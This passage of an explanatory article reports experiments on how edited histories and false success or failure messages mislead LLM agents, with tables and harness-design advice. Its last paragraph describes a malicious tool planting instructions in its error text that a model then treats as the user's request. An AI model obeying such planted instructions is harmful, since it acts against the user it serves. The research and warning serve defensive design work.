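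One possible reason is that the model treated the rewritten slot as finished and never went back to it. That can't be the whole explanation, because about two thirds of the loss came from other slots. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the loss in those other slots.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truthfulness, because the truthful note came in a user message and stated that the mistake was still in the plan, whereas the rewritten action appeared as the model's own work. Pakhomov and colleagues didn't test a false note or an accurate correction within the action itself, either of which would help separate these effects.

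The note's benefit also depended on including the correct value. In a separate test, a note that flagged the incorrect value but gave no replacement had no clear effect. A note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited history, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A harness that edits an agent's history often won't have the correct value.

### When the message and the database disagree

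In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues kept the history the same and changed the state of the apps the agent was using. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps where an agent might, for example, save a draft email. They froze runs of 65 tasks just after the agent's first successful change to the apps' database. They then kept or removed that change and, separately, showed the next model either a success or a failure message.

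| Message | Tasks completed, change absent | Tasks completed, change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The models did about equally well whenever the message was true. A false success message cost 16.9 points, probably because the model skipped work that still needed doing. A false failure message cost 10.4 points. The difference between the success message's effects in the two worlds was

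$$(48.9 - 38.5) - (28.5 - 45.4) = 27.3 \text{ points}$$

False failure messages led to duplicated work, as lost replies did in Li's sandbox. In 40 of the tasks, the original change had added a row to the database. Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message and in 4% after a true success message. GPT-5.5 did so in 19% and 11% of runs, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

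But GPT-5.5's task success depended on the message even more than Claude Sonnet 5's did, with a difference between the two worlds of 39 points against 15. Claude Sonnet 5 completed fewer tasks in every condition, so its success rate also had less room to fall. Pakhomov and colleagues tested six more models and found a clear effect in five of them, with estimates from 17 to 62 points. The exception, GPT-4o mini, often sent the original request again whatever the message or the database contained.

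The messages differed in the strength of their wording as well as in their truth. The failure message stated outright that no data had changed, while the success message was the app's ordinary confirmation. The stronger wording may account for some of the duplicated rows.

### Keeping the history true to the world

These results suggest that when software shortens, repairs or hands over an agent's history, the record of each action should match the action's effect on the world. If a wrong value is still in the plan, the software should leave the mistake visible in the history and add a correction. If the software undoes a change, it should record that too.

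Suppose a harness restores the invoice project to an earlier version but leaves a statement in the history that the latest patch is in place. The agent would then test the old code and blame the patch for any failure.

If a timeout leaves the outcome unknown, the history should record it as unknown, not as a failure. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking the outcome before each retry led to substantially fewer duplicates, which agrees with Li's results for lost replies.

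Another of Pakhomov and colleagues' tests counts against a strict version of the rule. They corrected the incorrect value in the AgentCE-Bench plan, so that the rewritten history matched the plan and the original history didn't. Under the rule, models should have done better with the rewritten history. Instead, GPT-5.5 did 5.5 points worse and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.5 points worse, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. A visible mistake may still be useful after someone has fixed it. The evidence against claiming a success that hasn't happened is therefore stronger than the evidence for tidying the history after a fix.

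The evidence also comes from only two benchmarks, and the researchers wrote the edits themselves. They didn't test software that summarises a whole history. Such software might omit a mistake without making a false claim about it. In AppWorld, all 72 successful changes in the original runs had really taken effect, so the disagreement between message and database was artificial. How often real systems produce such disagreements remains unknown.

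Advice in a new turn is also risky because the software may have misclassified the fault. If models are more likely to follow good advice when it is placed there, they are probably more likely to follow bad advice too. The note also copies a tool's error text into a message labeled as the user's. Woo and colleagues warn that a malicious tool could put instructions in its error message, which the model might then treat as the user's request.
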